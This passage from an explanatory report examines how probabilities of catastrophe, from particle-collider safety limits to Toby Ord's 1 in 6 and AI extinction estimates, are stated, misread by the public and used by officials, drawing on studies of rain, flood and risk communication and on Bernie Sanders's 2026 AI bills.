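| The Moon | Most favourable | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| The Moon | Intermediate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon | Most cautious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae | Main case | 1 in 50 million | – | 120 |

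An upper limit is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, not an estimate of the actual risk. The Moon's survival is equally compatible with a risk of 1 in 100,000 and with no risk at all, so a newspaper that reported "a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth" would be reporting a danger that the evidence does not establish. Kent's figures for expected deaths are also upper limits.

The physicists made the opposite mistake and read their limits as proof of safety. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that the two weaker Moon results left "a comfortable margin of error", though one of them allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the risk in each run were equal to their limit of 1 in 50 million, the chance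 of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%.

After Kent pointed out these errors, Busza's group withdrew the reassuring phrases. In their second version, they declined to say what level of risk is acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient by themselves. This was a proper scientific correction, but few people outside physics can have noticed it. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version. In April 2003, about three years after Kent raised the problem, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

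Kent found that consistency with the standards regulators already apply to radiation would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations. Dar's main limit, spread over ten years, is two million times higher. Neither group of physicists had compared its limits with any standard, though Kent's choice of standard can be disputed.

A much older figure shows how a probability can appear without a calculation behind it. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Their analysis gave strong physical reasons why it could not, but no probability. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly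 lower. When Kent asked about this in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Even a correctly stated limit assumes that the physicists made no mistake in deriving it. In their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (the Sandberg of the Oxford poll) showed how to allow for mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and arithmetic are all correct. Then

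P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The overall risk of a catastrophe, P(X), is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the safety report's argument is sound, P(X|A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. A safety report usually gives only P(X|A), and readers take it for P(X).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at no more than one in a billion. Suppose one such argument in a thousand contains a serious error, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds at most 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ to the overall chance of disaster. The case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the published limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If a refined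 calculation lowered the limit to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, because nobody has data for it. A flawed proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. If the risk given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is about two in a billion. A second argument also helps. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. It therefore mattered that Busza's group had a theoretical argument as well as the one based on the Moon, though the same four physicists vouched for both.

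Serious errors get past careful people. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. In 2007, a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva, broke apart in a test because its designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", as the director of the laboratory that built the unit put it. The error had also gone unnoticed in four engineering reviews.

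*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. The next major study, in 2008, argued that either such black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or they would already have destroyed certain white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

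In Johnson's account, the assurances about the LHC are physical arguments rather than a calculated probability, so journalists had no "1 in 50 million" to misread. But nobody can compare "safe" with a threshold like Kent's. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although he accepted that people were entitled to see CERN show that its arguments were valid. Johnson suspects that the researchers were working towards a result they had already chosen. A kinder interpretation is that Ellis thought the evidence from cosmic rays had settled the question, meaning that P(A) in the formula was practically 1.

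Kent's standard is in some tension with the formula. To show that a risk is below 1 in 10¹⁵, physicists would need either almost impossible confidence in their reasoning or good grounds for thinking that an error would be harmless. Price mentions the obvious complaint that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, nobody may ever do anything. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny.

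The possibility of error matters much less for large probabilities than for small ones. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 6, but has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the forecaster would say 1%. The corrected figure is 0.9 × 16.7% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 15%.

### Toby Ord's 1 in 6

Ord's best-known estimate is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Aird's database reproduces Ord's warnings that readers should not take his estimates as "completely objective" or precise, because they are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". On the usual meaning of that phrase, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to about 50%. But Ord also compared the risk to Russian roulette, which has exact odds, and it is understandable that readers remember that comparison rather than the warnings.

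Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential. That includes extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a tyranny that never ends. Ord had already allowed for people taking these risks more seriously in future, so someone who quotes 1 in 6 as the danger if governments do nothing understates Ord's view of that danger.

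Most of Ord's 1 in 6 comes from his judgement that the risk from AI is 1 in 10. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, put the risk from AI at 0.05% and asked readers not to take that figure very seriously either. Replacing Ord's AI figure with Fodor's would lower the total to about 7%. William MacAskill, another philosopher who works on the long-term future, had put existential risk for the whole century at 1%.

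In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian Treasury, gave a public lecture at the University of Tasmania, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors", and then cited Ord for a 1 in 6 chance of this happening in the next hundred years. He kept the number, the time horizon and the attribution to Ord, and correctly called the figure "one estimate". But he narrowed the event, since Ord's 1 in 6 also covers some futures in which people survive, and he left out Ord's order-of-magnitude warning and allowance for future efforts.

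Calling this change careless would be unfair. Leigh thanked Ord for comments on earlier drafts, so Ord either missed the change or didn't think it worth correcting. A little later, Leigh accepted that a disaster from which humanity could never recover might belong in the same category as extinction. He also warned that nobody can specify the probabilities of such events as an insurer would, though he didn't apply this to the 1 in 6. His economic argument relies instead on calculations by the economist Charles Jones, in which even a modest risk from AI justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing it.

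Leigh then told the audience that surveys of experts "have come up with similar figures", which is harder to defend. The Oxford poll's 19% is similar, but Aird's database also records a Metaculus median of 1% for extinction by 2100, and in the much larger AI Impacts surveys the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For the surveys, Leigh cites Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold*, which estimates how many people may one day live. It is at best a second-hand source for what experts think about extinction, and a reader who wanted to know which experts were surveyed, or what they were asked, would have to start there.

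## How members of the public read probabilities

Andrew Leigh's audience in Tasmania heard that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of going extinct in the next hundred years. A listener who remembered both numbers still had to work out what the 1 in 6 was a fraction of, how much of the danger lay in the next few years, and whether anyone had calculated the figure. Psychologists have mostly studied these questions using rain and floods. People probably interpret probabilities of rain better than probabilities of extinction, because they often hear rain forecasts and find out the next day whether it rained.

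### Thirty per cent of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what the forecast in the title means. They offered three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in the European cities, where the most common answer was "30% of the time". Europeans most often picked the correct answer as the worst of the three.

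Both wrong answers imply that it will definitely rain tomorrow, and that only the place or duration is uncertain. Someone who made the same mistake with a 10% chance that AI kills everyone might conclude that AI will definitely kill a tenth of humanity.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misreadings of probabilities to a missing reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He learned this only after he changed his wording and noticed that patients seemed less anxious.

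Hearing more forecasts helps only a little. Dutch forecasters had given chances of rain since 1975, while the mass media in Athens did not report them, yet among the European cities, people with longer exposure did not give better answers. Official explanations may have made things worse. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which repeats the mistake of reading the percentage as the share of the region that will get rain.

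Confusion about what a chance of rain means does little harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it gave the share of the day it would rain, and 51% among those who thought it gave the share of the area. People can learn from experience what to do about a 30% chance of rain even if they can't explain the figure, which isn't possible with a chance of extinction.

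Naming the reference class would have helped the psychiatrist's patients, but someone forecasting extinction has no record of similar cases to name. A young woman in Athens suggested a way around this when she explained a 30% chance of rain: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." By analogy, a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance imagines a hundred equally likely futures and expects everyone to die in ten of them.

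### The hundred-year flood

A return period has a reference class, since it is an average over many years, but people often think it means that events come at regular intervals. Researchers from the University of California at Berkeley asked residents of Stockton, California, about the term "100-year flood". Legally Sociable's *The correct interpretation of the concept of a 500 or 1,000 year* (2019) reports that 34% claimed to know the term and 2.6% defined it correctly. A common answer was that a major flood comes every hundred years.

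A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Richard Vogel, a hydrologist interviewed in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, thinks the term gives many people a false sense of security. If each year is independent, the chance of no such flood in n years is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Period | No flood | Exactly one | Two or more | At least one |
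|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 1% | – | 1% |
| 30 years | 74% | 22% | 4% | 26% |
| 100 years | 37% | 37% | 26% | 63% |

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so someone with a thirty-year mortgage on a house in the flood zone has about a one in four chance of seeing one before paying it off. A century with no such flood is about as likely as a century with exactly one, although the name suggests one per century.

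Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2017), in *Expressing Flood Likelihood*, tested whether the wording causes the mistake. According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, they showed 243 students a picture of an imaginary creek with flood levels marked on it. Some students saw the levels labelled with return periods such as "10-year", others with the equivalent yearly percentages, and others with only the letters A, B and C. Half of each group read that the creek had last reached the 10-year level (labelled 10% or A for the other groups) one year ago, and the other half read that it was ten years ago. The students then judged how likely another flood was.

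If the yearly chance of a flood is fixed, the date of the last flood makes no difference. But students who saw return periods thought a flood more likely when ten years had passed since the last one, as though another was due. Those who saw letters thought a flood more likely when the creek had flooded the year before, which is understandable because they had no other information about how often it floods. The percentage group was the least affected. In a second experiment, with 803 people online, both effects were absent in the percentage group and even larger in the other two groups. People tended to overestimate the risk, but those who saw percentages overestimated it least and were almost as concerned about the creek's neighbours as the others were.

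These results are a good reason not to state an extinction risk as a waiting time. A constant 10% chance per decade gives a mean wait of 95 years, and a reader who expects floods at regular intervals could easily take this to mean that humanity has 95 years left.

### One year or thirty

A drawback of yearly percentages is that 1% sounds too small to bother with. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two studies that people saw more danger in a flood risk described over a long period, such as thirty years, than over one year. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses also saw more risk than those who had not.

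Stating a risk over a longer period changes what people do as well as what they feel. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, gave people $95 and a choice between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. One participant in a hundred, chosen by lottery, played for real money. Half the participants saw the 1% and half saw the chance of at least one loss in thirty plays, which is 26%. In the first round, 58% of the first group took the certain loss, compared with 70% of the second. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance to another 2,076 people, the shares were 62% and 77%. The gap lasted through fifteen rounds, even though people learned after each one whether a flood had occurred.

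The effect was smaller among people who actually live on floodplains. About 72% of them bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure, and the thirty-year figure raised that share by six percentage points.

A 1% chance each year and a 26% chance over thirty years describe the same risk, so anyone who publishes a risk figure influences readers by choosing the period it covers. Thirty years makes sense for a homeowner because it matches the length of a mortgage. Extinction has no equally obvious period, so a forecaster can make the same belief look alarming or negligible by choosing a longer or shorter one.

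People also paid surprisingly little attention to the time horizon. In the last experiment, 2,303 people decided once whether to insure against a flood whose stated chance ranged from 1% to 87%, over either 10 or 200 years. A 26% chance over 10 years is about 3% a year, while the same chance over 200 years is about 0.15% a year. Yet for chances below 50%, people behaved much the same whichever period they saw. The longer period clearly discouraged them from buying insurance only at higher percentages.

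If readers treat extinction figures in the same way, "1 in 6 this century" will worry them more than "10% in ten years", even though the second implies almost six times the annual risk if the hazard is constant. A headline that left the ten years out of Hubinger's estimate would also change its meaning more than it changed readers' reactions.

When people do notice a time horizon, they may act as if the risk ends with it. In an experiment with several horizons, some participants read the chance of a flood within five years and others the chance within ten. Insurance purchases dipped just after year five in the first group and just after year ten in the second. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that people who had got through the stated period without a flood believed they were safe, although the yearly risk had not changed. A forecast with a 2027 horizon could likewise lead people to relax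 in January 2028.

### Ranges read as definite forecasts

Many people don't realise that a range of values in a forecast expresses uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes a temperature forecast with a bracket around the expected value. A prominent key explained that the actual temperature had an 80% chance of falling within the bracket, but 36% of participants still read the range as a definite forecast, with the daytime high at the top and the night-time low at the bottom.

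The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. It almost disappeared when they gave the same information in words alone, which 94% of people read correctly. Joslyn and Savelli think a picture makes a forecast look more concrete, and that people who believe they already understand it don't read the key. In another study they cite, a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map coloured by the chance of rain, thinking that stronger colours meant more rain.

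AI forecasters often show their predicted dates as curves or bars. A reader who sees a bar from 2027 to 2050 might think the technology will take that long to develop, but the bar shows how unsure the forecaster is about when it will arrive. A sentence such as "a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2050" seems less likely to be misread.

People expect a weather forecast to be uncertain even when it gives no range. Joslyn and Savelli found that people who saw a single temperature expected a wider spread of outcomes than people who saw the 80% range. Toby Ord may therefore be too pessimistic when he assumes that almost everyone hears "4 years" as "between 3 and 5". But people have years of experience with wrong weather forecasts, and a newcomer to AI forecasting has much less idea how wide a margin to allow.

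### Uncertainty and trust

Some experts leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average trust for all three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

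| What the text gave | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, as it should, but the small fall in trust could easily be due to chance. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by a full point. One explanation is that readers had to guess how much uncertainty "somewhat" meant and guessed too high, since the range was only about 5% either way. When the researchers repeated the test, the hedge again reduced trust in the number but no longer reduced trust in the writers.

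AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty "is fine". That is fair for statistics about the present, such as unemployment, which officials could in principle count exactly, but less clear for forecasts of extinction. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is right only to an order of magnitude, its range runs from about 5% to about 50%. Readers who accept a margin of 5% on a jobs figure might conclude from such a wide range, with some justification, that nobody knows anything.

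### What warnings about AI change

Forecasts of AI's arrival can have little effect on people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different dates, from 2026 to 2060, for the arrival of AI that could transform work. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected the losses or their support for measures such as retraining. People may have disbelieved the forecasts, or believed them and assumed that their own work was safe.

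ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reversed this result. It begins by claiming that Americans shrug at the prospect of losing their jobs in two years and "shrug a bit less" if it is 36 years away. The study found slightly more worry about the nearer date.

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and rejected it. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary that the study's 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". The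 phrase suggests that Hoes did not want to defend the warnings, which makes the finding more convincing. But the finding concerns individuals' worries, and extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) think warnings about extinction have left people's other worries intact but failed to move them to act. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of humanity to their own lives. A more precise probability would not remove any of these obstacles.

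Hearing the arguments at greater length may shift people's estimates more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. His 13-minute talk was followed by a longer conversation, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then by audience questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

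The change from 50% to 70% overstates how far most people moved, because participants chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers to the subject moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

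The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room with a speaker who had just argued for a high number. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and the results include only about half of the roughly 180 people there. Their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the researchers were not asked to assume that development would be unimpeded.

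The Harvard survey is more useful as evidence that concern doesn't depend on any particular number. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet 43% put the probability below 40%, so at least a third of the audience held both views. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement. The statement contains no probability, so a person who puts the risk at 1% can agree with it as sincerely as one who puts it at 90%. High public concern is therefore not evidence that the public has accepted a researcher's estimate, and doubts about the estimate need not reduce the concern.

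### What a percentage from an expert implies

Even a reader who understands what event and time period an estimate covers can be mistaken about where the number came from. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, describes a familiar argument in which an employee of an AI company gives a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, a critic accuses the employee of pretending to have a scientific model, and a defender replies that a probability is only a report of what someone believes. Valentine has some sympathy for the critic, because most of the probabilities people encounter are rain forecasts, surgical odds and polls, so they assume that an expert who states one has followed an established procedure.

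Valentine gives the example of a financial adviser who tells you that your savings have a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admits to having guessed. The adviser may have reported a sincere belief, but you would still be angry, because you would have relied on the number less if you had known it was a guess.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to both the number and the job title of the person giving it. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", non-technical people hear an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could at least study earlier outbreaks.

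The usual reply is that "probability" has always covered degrees of belief as well as counted frequencies. Even rain forecasts, Valentine's example of a proper procedure, mix the two. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote two German meteorologists who wrote that a published chance of rain is in most cases "only a subjective estimate of the consulting meteorologist". Greek officials told them that forecasters sometimes met just before a broadcast and debated until they agreed.

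Researchers who publish their beliefs as percentages are using the word correctly, but so was the financial adviser. Valentine's complaint is about what listeners will infer. The comparison with rain also leaves out the fact that only rain forecasters can build up a track record. That record lets listeners reasonably trust a chance of rain without knowing how the forecaster arrived at it, but they have no such reason to trust an extinction estimate. Assuming a track record is therefore a more serious mistake than assuming a calculation.

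Valentine and Gold both rely on their own sense of how ordinary people understand such numbers. The rain interviews suggest that some people understand them in a way neither assumes. Several people interviewed in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected it. Someone who read "a 5% chance of extinction, say scientists" that way would conclude that 95% of scientists see no danger.

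Gold advises warning people without giving numbers. This avoids a false impression of precision, but words are vague. In studies that Joslyn and Savelli cite, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and their interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. Valentine knows of no great solution and lists several options, each with a drawback. One is to keep the number but explain that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, and that 20% is the answer if somebody insists on one. But people who quote the number usually leave out such an explanation. Some reporters replaced even Hubinger's three-word qualifier, "I personally think", with "revelation" or "admission".

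## What officials do with the figures

Officials often learn of risk figures from the same news reports as everyone else, but they can respond by ordering studies, spending public money and proposing laws. A senator who quotes a 10–20% chance of extinction when proposing a law may be proposing it because of the figure, or may have already wanted it before hearing the figure.

### Three kinds of use

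Since the 1970s, researchers who study how governments use knowledge, including the sociologist Carol Weiss, have distinguished three kinds of use. Instrumental use means choosing an action because of the information. Conceptual use means seeing a problem differently, without necessarily knowing what to do about it. Symbolic use means citing the information to support a position one already holds.

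The dam above the town illustrates instrumental use. Suppose repairs cost $3 million and would cut the twenty-year chance of a $100 million failure from 5% to 1%. They would prevent an expected loss of $4 million (4% of $100 million), so they are worth the money. If the engineer had estimated 3% instead of 5%, repairs would prevent an expected loss of only $2 million and would not be worth the money. A calculation like this in the council's files, dated before the vote, would be good evidence that the estimate affected the decision.

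Evidence of conceptual use would be a change in officials' thinking that they themselves attribute to the figure. For example, a committee that had asked only about AI and jobs might start asking about loss of control, and its members might say that an estimate had prompted them. Without such a statement, it is difficult to attribute the change to the estimate, because estimates tend to appear around the same time as resignations, accidents and new products, which could also have caused it.

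Dates are the best evidence of symbolic use, because a figure can't have caused an official to propose a ban if the official heard it only afterwards. Symbolic use isn't necessarily dishonest. The official may believe the number, and quoting it may persuade others to act.

The RHIC collider is probably a case of instrumental use, if Kent is right that the physicists' first safety paper helped win government approval for the experiments.

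### How officials respond to numbers and words

Many national security officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that a number will make a guess look like a calculation. But words can mislead too, as they did before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in their written report only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

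*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make officials too ready to act. The researchers recruited 407 people at two US military colleges, mostly officers around the rank of colonel, with some civilians from intelligence agencies and the State Department. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria, and rated their support from 1 to 7. Some saw the chances in words such as "likely", and others saw percentages such as 65%. The researchers ran the same test online with 1,458 members of the public.

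In the table, p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording made no difference.

| Group | Operations | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | Raid, drone strike and military aid | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same college | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
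| 1,458 members of the public | Raid, drone strike and military aid | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Comparing the same operation removes the apparent disagreement between the two colleges. Officials at both were less willing to support the hostage raid when they saw numbers, by nearly a full point. Numbers made no clear difference to officials' support for the drone strike or the military aid. At Air University, people who saw numbers were also more inclined to wait for more information, averaging 4.11 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.14 for those who saw words.

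Friedman and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that numbers let people combine probabilities. In the raid with middling odds, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound, and an 80% chance that soldiers could get them out alive if they were. Multiplying these gives only a 52% chance of success. Someone who reads "likely" and "very likely" can't do that calculation and may well overestimate the odds.

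The results are evidence against the fear that a percentage makes officials rush into action. Their implications for a 10% chance of extinction from AI are less clear, because a cautious official could want either to slow AI companies down or to see more evidence before regulating them.

Officials did worse when they had to produce numbers themselves. The 208 at the National War College answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. One group answered in percentages and the other chose from seven set phrases. The researchers scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Giving a false statement a 90% chance scores 0.81, while giving it 70% scores 0.49. The percentage group scored 14% worse on average, mainly because its answers were more extreme. Its estimates lay an average of 26 percentage points from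 50%, compared with 19 for the phrase group.

That comparison depends on how phrases are converted into numbers, and other conversions shrank the gap to between 6% and 11%. Among the better half of the forecasters, there was no clear gap. Training also seems to reduce overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

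### Good news and margins of error

Because risk figures are uncertain, an official has to decide how far to move towards a new one. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how 400 people did this. They met most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were aid workers and researchers, so the main results describe a mixed group.

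Participants estimated how much a cash-transfer or school-meals programme would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to a range of answers. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated again. One result was randomly two percentage points better or worse than the person had expected. The margins of error were also randomly wide, narrow or absent.

The weight a person gives to new evidence is k in this formula:

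new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

Someone who expected a gain of 2 points, saw evidence of 4 and moved to 3 has a k of 0.5. The ideal k is V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the old belief and W is the variance of the new evidence. It is 0.5 when the belief and the evidence are equally uncertain, and 0.25 when the evidence has three times the variance of the belief.

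People gave more weight to good news than to bad. Among answers with a k between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that allows for some imprecise use of the on-screen sliders, k was 0.17 higher when the news was better than expected. Among answers with a k between 0 and 1, the difference was only 0.08 and could have been chance.

The evidence that people neglect margins of error is weaker. Participants gave results with wide margins about 0.12 more weight, relative to results with narrow ones, than an ideal reader would, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three tests. When 308 of them divided real money between programmes, they gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 more to further research if the margins were wide. So participants noticed the uncertainty, though they may not have allowed for it fully.

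Vivalt and Coville simulated how such errors would add up over six studies. The typical respondent would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the ideal reader, and would have a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. They were not significantly more biased in how they updated, but the sample included so few policymakers that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

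If the same bias towards good news applies to risk figures, where good news is a low number, an official who expects a 5% risk will move further on hearing 1% than on hearing 9%. This is a guess, because the experiment was about the benefits of aid programmes, and people may respond differently to dangers. A separate finding, which may be easier to apply, is that people responded better to the precision of a result when they saw the sample size rather than the equivalent margin of error. Telling an official that 162 people answered a survey question may therefore work better than giving a range.

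### Bernie Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried harder than most American politicians to turn warnings about AI into law, and the dates of his 2026 statements can be compared.

| Date in 2026 | What Sanders did | Grounds he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Announced a coming bill to halt new AI data centres | Job losses, children, the environment, "a real chance" of losing control |
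| April | Posted on X and held a panel with American and Chinese scientists | Hinton's 10–20%, the 2023 statement on extinction |
| 10 August | Asked AI companies to pause | Recent incidents and the companies' own promises |
| 3 September | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence | Company leaders' admissions and a hacking incident |
| 16 September | Planned date of a private Senate briefing | AI's "extraordinary dangers" |
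| 23 September | Unveiled the bill | Superintelligence could act outside human control |

In his February speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders told the Senate that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including those of 47% of truck drivers and 89% of fast-food workers. These figures came from a report he had released himself. He gave no percentage for the danger to humanity, but said that Hinton and other experts had told him of "a real chance" that people could lose control to AI. He also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but didn't mention that this refers to tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate.

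In the spring, Sanders cited Hinton's extinction figure on X. As Kashmir Reader reports it, he gave odds of between 10 and 20 percent that AI wipes out humanity, with no time horizon. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that at the April panel he pointed to the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat.

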